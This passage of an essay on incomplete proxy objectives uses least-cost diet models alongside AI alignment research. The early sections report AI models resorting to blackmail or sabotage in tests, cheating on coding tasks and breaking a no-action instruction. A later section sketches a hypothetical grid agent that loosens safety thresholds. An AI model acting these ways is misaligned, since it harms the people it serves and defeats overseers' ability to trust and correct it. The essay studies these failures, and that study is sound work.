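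A few patches are compatible with many rules. A ban on beans could reflect a dislike of legumes, of dried food or of anything that takes hours to cook. One commenter on Armstrong's post argues that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Someone replies in the thread that the simplest rule can be wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the evidence best. Armstrong raises a similar worry in the post, that the system might learn to manipulate people. Judging by a later comment, he seems to have lost confidence in the post since then.

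Recent experiments give the idea more support than he had. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with an Anthropic model that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting.

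Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, as a kind of patch, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training. Training on examples of an assistant advising users on their own ethical dilemmas improved both the test results and a broader assessment, even though the examples hardly resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their evaluations cover a finite set of situations.

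Even plain penalties can generalize. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalizing a small model for cheating during training also reduced its cheating on two other coding tests, from 38 to 15 percent on one and from 14 to 3 percent on the other.

So the strong version of the nearest-unblocked argument, in which each patch stops only what it explicitly forbids, is wrong about systems that learn from examples. A weaker version still holds, because such a system may learn a rule that differs from the intended one in cases nobody has tested. The simulated regulations also show what can happen when training keeps rewarding the outcome the patches are meant to prevent.

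### When patching can end

Patching is likely to work when there are few items to patch, someone checks each answer before using it, and mistakes do little harm. Dantzig met all three conditions. He could in principle cap every food on his list, he read each menu to Anne before she cooked it, and the worst result of a mistake was a mouthful of brine.

Some AI systems work in settings nearly as closed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a language model cheated on software-repair tasks during training, for example by looking for a newer release that already contained the fix. Its developers had a separate AI agent search the training environments for weaknesses, fixed those it found and repeated the process until it found no more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tightening the test environment cut cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the models completed about as many tasks as before.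 Both results are encouraging, but a more capable agent might find weaknesses that the search agent missed.

The condition that the number of items is small fails outright for a capable agent acting in the world. Nobody can list every action open to an agent that writes software, sends messages and hires people, and more actions become available as the agent improves.

Inspection fails more gradually. People can require an agent to submit its plans before acting, but they may not read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who stop paying close attention to the steps they approve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.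 A flaw in a long technical plan can also be harder to notice than 500 gallons of vinegar in a diet.

An agent's bad draft does little harm, but some actions on live systems are hard to undo. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as planning how to reverse a failed software release, with an instruction not to carry out the reversal or change live traffic. Long-running agents periodically replace their record of the work with a shorter summary. In the cases the paper describes, agents took the same early steps and broke the instruction only after the summary had left it out. A linear program keeps every constraint it is given, so Dantzig had to add the limit on bouillon cubes only once.

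## How much harm an omitted preference can do

The man in the invented shop loses very little when the analyst forgets that he likes chicken. If 100 grams of it gives him 65 cents' worth of pleasure, his best plan gives him 72.2 cents' worth a day and costs 64.6 cents more than flour and beans, so the omission costs him 7.6 cents a day. Arbital's thought experiments, in which an AI drugs people to make them happy, suggest that an omission can also end in disaster. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out conditions under which the loss has no limit, but several of those conditions don't hold for diets.

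### A shared limit

In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine acts for the person, but its objective is a proxy that mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute, and the person's utility *U* rises with every one of them. The attributes compete for limited resources:

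$$C(s) \le 0, \qquad s_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,L$$

Here *C* also increases with every attribute, and *b* is the lowest value an attribute can take. The machine can change the world in any way that stays within these limits, and it eventually maximizes its proxy.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers choose a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement.

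Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, and the machine changes both members of each pair equally.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
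| Back to the original utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine helps at first, even as it begins to take resources from diversity and well-being. Once all four attributes reach 5, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. The last 1 percent of improvement in the proxy uses up the remaining two units of diversity and well-being.

### When the loss has no limit

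Theorem 1 in the paper is that if the machine's changes settle at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute such as diversity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This may not be very bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The site still ends with 14.1 of a possible 20. Their example can't show an unlimited loss, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them.

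An example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), can show it. The two attributes are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the limit is:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state has 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximizes only happiness reduces beauty to its minimum. If the minimum is 0, happiness and the total are both 4.25. If the minimum is −10, happiness is 4.32 and the total is −5.68. Lowering the minimum from 0 to −10 thus adds only 0.07 units of happiness and removes 10 units of beauty, and lowering it more would reduce the total further.

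Theorem 2 generalizes this. Pick any level of utility, however low. If a condition known as compactness holds, then every incomplete proxy eventually takes the person down to that level or below it, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy escapes this result. Formally, the condition is that for every number *u*, the following set is closed and bounded:

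$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

If you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than *u*. Beauty can't keep falling forever while happiness makes up for it, because happiness soon reaches the limit. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, since the more the person has of an attribute, the less they gain from spending another unit of resources on it.

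Neth also shows how compactness can fail. Suppose a person's utility is *x* + 2*y*, the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy mentions only *y*. Each unit of *x* the machine gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is always worth twice as much. Maximizing *y* alone is therefore what the person would want, however low *x* goes.

### Testing the premises on a diet

A least-cost diet program satisfies two of the model's premises, because its proxy, the money saved on food, is incomplete and the program optimizes it completely. The other premises hold only in part or not at all.

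One premise of Theorem 1 is that giving up some of an unmentioned attribute always frees resources for the proxy. This is only partly true of diets. In Google's solution to Stigler's problem, five nutrients are exactly at their minimum, much as the theorem predicts, but protein is well above its minimum because the cheapest foods contain it and cutting it would save nothing. Likewise, the program removes pleasures that cost money, but it doesn't necessarily choose the least pleasant diet.

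Theorem 2 also requires an unmentioned attribute that can fall very far. Stigler's nutrient requirements keep nine of the things a man needs for his health from falling that far. Without an energy requirement, Wallingford and Masters's two-food example produced a diet on which a woman would starve. Forgetting taste is much less serious than forgetting calories, although each is a single omission.

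Compactness is also doubtful because, as Neth points out, it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than *u*, every state that the resources allow is at least as good as *u*, including states in which some attribute has fallen without limit, so the set of allowed states at least as good as *u* isn't bounded. If there is a limit to how bad a diet can be for someone, Theorem 2 doesn't apply to that person's diet.

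A simple calculation gives a limit that does apply. Let *p* be the pleasure of a diet in money and *c* its cost. Let *x*\* be the cheapest adequate diet and *x̂* the one that would be best for the man. By eating the cheapest diet he loses:

$$[\,p(\hat{x}) - c(\hat{x})\,] - [\,p(x^*) - c(x^*)\,] \ \le\ p(\hat{x}) - p(x^*)$$

The inequality holds because the cheapest diet costs no more than the best one. So he can't lose more from the omission than the difference in pleasure between the two diets. In the shop that difference is worth 72.2 cents a day, and he actually loses about a tenth of it.

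He could still end up worse off than he is today. Neth proposes a condition for this, called Actual Balance, to replace compactness. Some unmentioned attribute must be above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present. For a diet, this means the man prefers what he eats now to the dullest diet, even after counting the savings. In 1939, someone living on the Bureau of Home Economics' bare minimum diet could have saved $38 to $64 a year by switching to Stigler's. A very poor man might have switched, but most people would probably have kept eating what they already ate.

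Finally, the machine in the model changes the world directly, whereas Stigler's calculation produced only a list of foods. Someone who compares the list with their present diet and chooses the better one loses at most the time spent reading it. This protects them only if they notice what is wrong with the list. They will notice a lack of flavor at the first meal, but a lack of a vitamin that nobody thought to require may take months to show.

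The model therefore gives good reason to expect a diet program to neglect taste, but no reason to expect an unlimited loss.

### When a machine carries out the plan

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures harm against a *baseline value*, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI agent. This makes the importance of refusal clear. An agent that does worse than the baseline is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since it might only have knocked over a vase.

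To measure the degree of harm, they add an *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that has no connection to what people want. This is usually far below the baseline, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and evolution has suited them to things like the oxygen in the air. The degree of harm can be written as a fraction:

$$\frac{V_{\text{baseline}} - V_{\text{agent}}}{V_{\text{baseline}} - V_{\text{orthogonal}}}$$

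At 0 the agent has done no harm, and at 1 it has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

Someone who can refuse advice can always fall back on the baseline. An agent that orders the groceries removes this option until the delivery arrives, but a week of flour and beans is only slightly worse than the baseline. Suppose the agent can also spend the man's savings and sign contracts for him, and its objective is to minimize what he spends on food for the rest of his life. It might commit him to ten years of flour, or give up his apartment for one in a town where beans are cheaper. The objective is no worse than before, but his savings, home and friendships are now unmentioned attributes that the agent can reduce, and nobody compares its plan with the alternative before it acts.

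### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2). On the website, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and utility would rise to 19.5, close to the best possible. This is difficult because the machine must hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Diet researchers do something similar by keeping their plans close to what people already eat.

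Another remedy is for the person to check the machine at regular intervals and either switch it off or give it a new proxy. Without further assumptions, the machine might destroy an enormous amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing (Proposition 3).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only when this helps to raise the proxy. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resources:

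$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

For the website, the sensitivity to an attribute is 1/(2*s*), where *s* is the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was a good choice at that point. By Theorem 3, small, efficient improvements in such a proxy also improve utility. Once every attribute reaches 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the designers should stop the machine.

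A person can take many such steps in a row, changing the proxy as the sensitivities change (Proposition 4), but only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Dantzig's corrections to his diet were safer because Anne heard about each menu before anybody ate it.

Combining the two remedies is certain to reach the best state (Proposition 5), though neither is certain to do so alone. At each check, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine trades only between those two, holding the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this needs the difficult assumptions of both remedies.

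Neth objects that people who could measure everything they value, and its sensitivity, would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimizing the best proxy available, stopping if things get worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires people to judge only whether life is improving, but even that can be hard when harm appears late or has several possible causes. An AI system must also allow people to stop it.

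Neth also proposes that an omitted preference is worth finding out if the effort would reduce utility by less than optimizing the proxy does. For the website, optimizing the proxy loses 5.9 units. For the man in the shop, it loses 7.6 cents a day, which would justify a quick question about chicken but not a long interview.

### Objectives that mention everything

Listing every attribute doesn't solve the problem if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that rise with everything people value but make the wrong trade-offs. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that for every point on it, some proxy of this kind leads there, so the worst such proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier.

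In the website example, the worst point has 10 units of revenue and nothing else. A proxy that gives revenue a weight of 100 and the other attributes a weight of 1 ends up very close to that point, with a utility of 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out diversity and well-being. Cross and colleagues' own example is a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The agent might still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

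They also prove that a proxy can agree with people's values almost everywhere and still be disastrous if it gives its highest score to one terrible state. The wrong entry for vinegar in Dantzig's food data was an error of this kind. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews related results on how common extreme errors are. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes, optimizing the proxy hard remains useful. As the errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful.

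Cross and colleagues show only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they say they can't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Their informal summary, *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, adds that a proxy close to people's values in every state would rule out the worst outcomes, because the loss can't exceed twice the proxy's largest error. They doubt anyone could guarantee this closeness for the whole world, but an analyst could at least check every entry in a list of 500 foods.

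One kind of wrong weight comes from confusing what people want with how they get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumes she prefers the taste will cook more vegetables.

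A mathematical example shows that slightly confusing a means with an end can produce the worst possible result. An agent starts in a common state worth 0 and can try to reach an intermediate state worth −1, which leads to a goal worth 100 and then back to the start. If each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 percent of the time, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 a step. Now suppose the proxy reward that the agent optimizes wrongly gives the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal. Staying there earns 5 proxy points a step, while repeating the cycle earns about 1, so the agent stays and the person gets −1 at every step.

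The example requires that the agent can't reach the goal often and can stay at the unpleasant intermediate step indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues suggest that therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder could meet both conditions. An AI therapist that is rewarded whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute might repeat that exercise forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. They have proved the result only for their three-state example, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real cases.

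Diet programs mostly avoid pushing a nutrient past the point where it is useful, because they treat nutrients as requirements. Calcium is a means to health, but once the diet contains enough, adding more does not improve the program's result. A program that maximized calcium would keep adding it beyond that point.

### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that setting objectives in advance becomes hopeless once agents are capable enough. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, such as whether the lights stay on, and not the actions that lead to them. A coding agent that manages a power grid might reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns. Its designers could forbid this once they noticed it, but they could not list every possible failure in advance. An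 agent acting at random would do little damage, because damaging a power grid takes skill.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, *I*, that a safe objective must contain about what people want:

$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\, D$$

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. *D* measures how far a safe result is from what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. If outcomes are hard to achieve reliably, the objective has to identify many safe ones so that the agent has alternatives.

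This minimum depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose a safe result is worth 0.5, an arbitrary goal gives 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues have much larger quantities in mind for the coding agent, with terabytes to describe one safe outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to describe.

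The theorem also assumes that learning how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value any other. This is untrue of diets, since someone who refuses two pounds of bran will probably refuse two pounds of molasses. Marklund and colleagues prove another version in which the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that the requirement would usually still be enormous, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

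Marklund and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that, under a mild condition, an agent that optimizes to some limited degree does better than an uninformed one, even when the objective contains little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Developers already apply such limits when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early. But this also limits how useful the agent can be, so Marklund and colleagues are more interested in the second solution, which is to update the objective while the agent works, for instance by letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

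It isn't clear how far the theorem applies to current AI models. Developers usually stop training a model before they deploy it, so it isn't explicitly maximizing an objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when that would be dangerous.

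## Taste and variety: measuring them and pricing them

Diet researchers first added palatability back into the diet problem. Palatability depends on how much a person likes each food and how well that liking lasts when they eat it repeatedly. Someone can love shellfish and still dread a fifth day of it, or feel little about bread and eat it happily every morning. The man in the invented shop gave chicken a fixed value that didn't account for repetition, so the program could feed him only chicken at every meal.

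### How repetition changes liking

People who eat one food until they have had enough find it less pleasant, but very different foods keep their appeal. Psychologists call this *sensory-specific satiety*. *Effects of Food Quality, Quantity, and Variety on Intake* (Rolls, 1995) reviews experiments on how this affects the amount people eat. People ate 60 percent more energy in a varied four-course meal than in a meal of just one of its foods. Offering sandwiches with four different fillings raised intake by 33 percent. Three yogurts that differed in flavor, appearance and texture raised intake by 20 percent compared with the person's favorite yogurt alone, and three shapes of pasta raised it by 15 percent. But three yogurts that differed only in flavor had no effect, so adding items to a menu doesn't always make it more varied to the person eating.

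Eating one food also makes similar foods less appealing. In other experiments that Rolls describes, people found raspberry gelatin less pleasant after eating orange gelatin, and consommé less pleasant after eating tomato soup.

People tire of repeated food over days as well as within a meal. Meiselman (2000), in *The effects of variety and monotony on food acceptance and intake*, compared five days of the same midday meal with a week of varied meals. Liking and intake fell only in the repetitive week. Ratings stayed high even then, which shows that people can tire of food they still like. They tired of the green beans but not of the potatoes. According to FoodNavigator's *Does menu diversity lead to over-eating?* (2011), a team led by Leonard Epstein at Buffalo gave people the same food either daily or weekly, and only the daily group got used to it faster and ate less.

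The longest-lasting effects come from army studies of the 1950s, which Rolls also reviews. Soldiers who kept eating canned meats came to dislike them strongly, and still disliked them three to six months after the study. Repetition didn't have this effect with bread, dairy products, cereal, coffee, canned fruit or desserts. The soldiers hadn't much liked the canned meats to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. Later work on "time-preference curves" found a similar division. People greatly want meat or shellfish after three months without it and may not want it at all the day after eating it, whereas they can eat bread, salad or potatoes daily.

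Satisfaction with a menu also depends on who plans it. In a 1961 study, people were as satisfied with a three-day menu they had planned themselves as with a six-day menu someone else had planned.

A program needs numbers for taste and variety, and the obvious way to get them is to ask people to rate their food. *Food acceptability in field studies with US army men and women* (de Graaf, Kramer and colleagues) tested how well ratings predict how much people eat outside the laboratory. In four studies lasting 4 to 11 days, 307 men and 119 women rated packaged rations from 1 to 9 and recorded how much they ate. The correlations between liking and intake ranged from 0.22 to 0.62 for main dishes, whereas laboratory studies had found correlations as high as 0.8 or 0.9.

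One reason is that the soldiers finished 87 percent of their main dishes, which left little variation for the ratings to explain. Even when they disliked a dish extremely, they ate about half of it on average. Their choices were more informative. Soldiers who could choose took a dish again less than 25 percent of the time if they had first rated it 4 or lower, and about half the time if they had rated it 8 or 9. The studies were short and some dishes ran out, so the second figure may understate how often people return to a favorite.

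### Requiring what most families buy

Victor Smith, an economist at Michigan State University, used surveys and spending data rather than ratings to decide which foods a diet must contain. Locks summarizes the models, which Smith developed between 1959 and 1963.

Smith planned food for a family of three in Lansing, Michigan, at May 1955 prices. His "midget model" had only nutritional requirements, and its cheapest diet cost 33.6 cents per person per day and consisted of milk, margarine, carrots, potatoes, ham and enriched flour. A second version added five cooking aids, such as baking powder and vinegar, for turning the ingredients into meals. The "small model" then limited some foods, required certain amounts of others, and added *complementarity* constraints for foods that people eat together, such as bread and butter.

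Smith's "large model" required minimum amounts of 41 foods that at least 90 percent of the surveyed families ate. Its diet had 62 items and cost 52.3 cents per person per day, about 56 percent more than the midget model's. Because 41 foods were mandatory, the program selected at most 21 items by cost.

The 90 percent rule has the advantage that families, not the analyst, supply the list. But it can only find tastes that nearly everybody shares. If half the families love a food and the other half never eat it, the rule leaves it out for everyone. Families also buy some foods because they are cheap, so their purchases only partly reflect their tastes.

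Smith coined the term *Stigler gap* in 1963 for the difference in cost between a subsistence diet and one that also satisfies taste or cultural preferences. Locks set out to measure this gap.

### Locks's two diets

Locks used 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, at January 1976 prices, to plan a month of meals for a moderately active man aged 23 to 50. Both resulting diets consist of whole servings and have lower limits for 11 nutrients and upper limits for nearly all of them.

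The first model's only other rule was a cap of 90 servings of any food a month, or one at each meal. Its diet has 20 foods and costs $15.55 a month, or 52 cents a day. The man gets both white and brown sugar at every meal, along with almonds and an ounce of margarine. Hominy grits, chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers each appear at all but one or two meals a month. Most of the rest is pinto beans, bread, mayonnaise and cabbage. Locks says the diet is sweet because calories are expensive to supply in a least-cost diet and sugar provides them cheaply.

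For the second model, Locks gave each food a *separation rating* (SR), a dietitian's term for the minimum number of meals between two servings of the same food. The month has 90 meals. Each serving uses up its own meal and the SR meals that must follow before the next one, so the most servings the month can hold is:

$$\text{cap} = \frac{90}{SR + 1}$$

A food rated 8 can appear ten times a month, or once every three days, while a food rated 0 can appear at every meal. The program applies only the monthly cap, so the cook still has to space out the servings.

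Locks also added 12 palatability rules. The table shows how the diet met eight of them.

| Rule (servings a month) | What the diet contains |
|---|---|
| At least 60 of milk | 60 |
| At least 60 of meat, poultry or fish | 60, all meat or chicken |
| At least 120 of bread and cereal products | 120 |
| At least 30 of fresh fruit or juice | 8 of bananas, 22 of juice |
| At most 30 of breakfast cereal | 30 |
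| At most 90 of butter or margarine | 90 of margarine |
| At most 10 of nonfruit desserts | 10 in the dessert category |
| At most 4 of fish | None |

The new diet has 68 foods and costs $34.51 a month, or $1.15 a day. The Stigler gap is about 63 cents a day, which is more than the subsistence diet costs. Two nutrition consultants thought the new diet was relatively good, but nobody tried living on it.

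The diet is certainly more varied, but 56 of its 68 foods are at their caps. The program bought the cheapest suitable food until it reached the limit, then moved to the next cheapest, so the variety came from the rules, despite the objective. Little improved where the rules were loose. For example, the man still gets an ounce of margarine at every meal. The dessert rule also seems to have had a loophole, because Locks's list puts macaroon, oatmeal and sandwich cookies under cereal products, with six servings of each.

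The itemized bills help show what the 63 cents pays for. The second diet includes about $11.60 a month of meat and chicken and about $6.40 of milk, while the subsistence diet has 77 cents' worth of kidney and liver and no milk. These foods account for roughly $17 of the $19 monthly difference. The variety and meat rules increase each other's cost, however, so the bills don't show that variety is cheap and meat is expensive. Without separation ratings, the program could have met the meat rule with 60 small servings of Vienna sausage at 4 cents each, for $2.40. With the ratings, it bought only four servings of Vienna sausage and had to buy hamburger, chuck and chicken as well.

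### Making preference the objective

A program that minimizes cost will always satisfy a palatability rule in the cheapest way the rule allows. Balintfy (1964), a business school researcher who developed menu-planning software for hospitals, defined a "menu problem" in which the program chooses dishes for a sequence of days and can either minimize cost or maximize a measure of the eaters' satisfaction. His first model minimized cost, according to *Recipe-based diet-planning modelling system*, and he turned to maximizing preference in the 1970s.

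That required a way to measure how preference depends on repetition. *Modeling Food Preferences Over Time*, which he wrote with two colleagues in 1974, reports experiments on how much people want a dish after different lengths of time without it. For most people the desire rises with time but by less and less, giving a curve that climbs and then flattens. The simplest formula with this shape, where *t* is the number of days since the last serving, is:

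$$h(t) = a - \frac{k}{t}$$

Here *a* is how much the person likes the dish after a long break, and *k* is how much repetition spoils it. If a cook serves the dish *x* times in a 30-day month at even intervals, then *t* is 30/*x* and each serving is worth *a* − *bx*, where *b* is *k*/30. The month's total is:

$$U(x) = ax - bx^2$$

This total rises, peaks at *x* = *a*/(2*b*) and then falls. In the experiments, the frequency people said they preferred was at such a peak. Three or four questions per dish were enough to estimate a person's curve, so it is practical to survey a large population about a long menu.

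Suppose the first serving of chicken in a month is worth about a dollar to the man in the shop, and each serving a month lowers the value of every serving by 2 cents. Then *a* is $1.00 and *b* is $0.02. If chicken were free, he would want it 25 times a month. Adding 100 grams to a day's diet costs him 58 cents, so his best number is (1.00 − 0.58)/0.04, or between 10 and 11. If the price rises by 10 cents, the best number falls to eight. With a fixed value per gram, a small change in price could remove chicken from his diet.

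For a whole menu, with a budget *B*, the problem becomes:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \left(a_i x_i - b_i x_i^2\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B$$

along with the nutritional requirements. This objective isn't linear, so the optimum need not be at a corner. The fifteenth serving of a favorite dish may add less pleasure per dollar than the first serving of something the person likes only moderately. The program therefore varies the menu without a rule telling it to.

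### The cost of decent subsistence

Balintfy used this approach in *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979) to define a budget that takes account of taste. A person with very little money has to fill up on cheap food to get enough calories. Relaxing the calorie requirement slightly would let them swap some of that food for something they like more. The gain in preference per calorie is the *marginal utility of calories*, a shadow price measured in pleasure instead of money. It shrinks as the budget grows, and the cost of decent subsistence is the budget at which it reaches zero.

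In an invented example, a man lives on flour and chicken at the shop's prices and needs 2,400 kilocalories a day, ignoring protein. He gives *f* hundred grams of flour a score of 4*f* − 0.25*f*² and *c* hundred grams of chicken a score of 10*c* − *c*². With a dollar a day, he would most enjoy 576 grams of flour and 53 grams of chicken, but they supply only about 2,120 kilocalories. To get enough on the same dollar, he must eat 662 grams of flour and 42 grams of chicken. At $1.63 a day, the diet he enjoys most (613 grams of flour and 127 grams of chicken) supplies exactly 2,400 kilocalories, so the requirement no longer reduces his enjoyment. His cost of decent subsistence is therefore $1.63, whereas the calories alone would cost 69 cents.

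Balintfy estimated the cost of decent subsistence from US Department of Agriculture data on food groups for two periods a decade apart. It rose slightly faster than food prices and was very sensitive to the nutritional requirements. He discussed using it to set income support. The obvious advantage is that nobody has to decide how many servings of meat are decent. But "decent" means only that eating enough no longer conflicts with eating what one likes best for the money, and a person can reach that point on a dull diet. Someone who loves bread will also have a lower cost of decent subsistence than someone who loves shellfish, and a government might not want to pay the second person more.

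### Rules or a measured preference

The choice between the two methods partly determines who defines a good diet. Dietitians or analysts write the rules, although Smith took some of his from families' habits. A preference function comes from the people who will eat the food. This is a strong argument for the function, particularly in a hospital or an army, where the eaters have no other way to influence the menu. But rules are easier to read and correct, and they suit firm limits, such as a person's refusal to eat liver.

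A rule is also a crude description of taste. If a food is capped at ten servings, the tenth is completely acceptable and the eleventh is forbidden, however cheap or welcome it would be. A minimum of 60 servings of meat counts chicken and tripe equally. The function can make these trade-offs, but its accuracy depends on the answers used to build it. The soldiers in De Graaf and colleagues' study didn't rate consistently. The correlation between a soldier's first rating of a main dish and the average of later ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, depending on the group.

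Averaging over many people reduces this noise but hides individual tastes. If half the diners love a dish and half hate it, the average is the same as if everyone were indifferent. *Linear programming techniques for the construction of palatable human diets* (1994) rejects cost as the objective for most human diets, partly because the resulting diets are unpalatable both in general and to particular individuals.

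Simple preference functions also add up the value of each dish as if the others didn't matter. Balintfy and Dahiya (1973), in *Statistical Estimation of the Coefficient of Pairwise Compatibility for Menu Items*, call the evidence against this assumption overwhelming, because people find that some dishes go together and others don't. They favor having the program first choose the best-liked dishes for the whole period, then combining those dishes into meals in a separate scheduling step.

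For the second step, they propose a measure based on what diners select. The compatibility of two dishes is the probability that a diner who has taken the first also takes the second, minus the probability that any diner takes the second. If 40 percent of all diners take mashed potatoes, but 70 percent of diners who take meatloaf also take mashed potatoes, the compatibility of meatloaf with mashed potatoes is 0.3. A negative number means the dishes clash. The measure covers only pairs, a limit that Balintfy and Dahiya call arbitrary.

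Locks's ratings and the simple preference function share another weakness in that they track repetition one food at a time. The gelatin and soup experiments suggest that people also tire of foods that resemble each other, yet Locks's man can eat an oatmeal cookie one day and a sandwich cookie the next without coming near either cap. Neither method accounts for the benefit of letting people choose, which the 1961 menu study found to be large.

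### One town and one year

Smith, Foytik and Locks priced palatability by adding rules to a least-cost diet. The table gives their results in cents per person per day, assuming a 30-day month for Foytik's two couples.

| Study | Prices | Nutrition only | With palatability rules | Stigler gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, family of three | 1955 | 34 | 52 | 19 |
| Foytik, retired couple | 1972–73 | 25 | 48 | 22 |
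| Foytik, younger couple | 1972–73 | 31 | 57 | 27 |
| Locks, one man | 1976 | 52 | 115 | 63 |

Inflation explains some of the differences, but the percentage increases differ too. The rules add about 56 percent to the cost in Smith's study, nearly 90 percent in Foytik's and 122 percent in Locks's. The three studies used different rules, nutrients and kinds of household, so these figures don't show that the price of taste rose.

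The gap for a given household also depends heavily on who sets the standard. For a retired couple like Foytik's, the US Department of Agriculture's "low-cost" plan cost $77.40 a month, compared with $28.60 under Foytik's rules. Measured against the department's plan, the gap would be about $1.04 per person per day instead of 22 cents. That isn't strictly a Stigler gap, because the department's plan didn't minimize cost, but Foytik attributes almost all of the difference between the two palatable diets to their cultural standards. The department's dietitians included three times as much meat and 75 percent more eggs than Foytik did.

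Comparisons between countries are harder still. Locks notes that the nutritionally efficient foods Smith later found for regions of Nigeria included millet, goat meat, beer and kola nut, none of which appear in the American least-cost diets. Masters and colleagues report that the cheapest healthy diet typically costs $3 to $4 a day in rich and poor countries, after adjusting for price levels, but actual spending on food rises with income. If analysts base their palatability rules on what people usually buy, the cost gap between the cheapest healthy diet and a palatable one will tend to be larger in rich countries, even where food is no more expensive.

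Locks was cautious about the 63 cents for similar reasons and left open whether the Stigler gap was a useful concept. The gap is useful for comparing two diets when the analyst publishes the rules, because a reader who disagrees with a rule can change it and rerun the program. Foytik similarly asked for an explicit statement of the standard behind any palatable diet and an estimate of how much that standard adds to the cost.

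## Culture and habit: staying close to what people already eat

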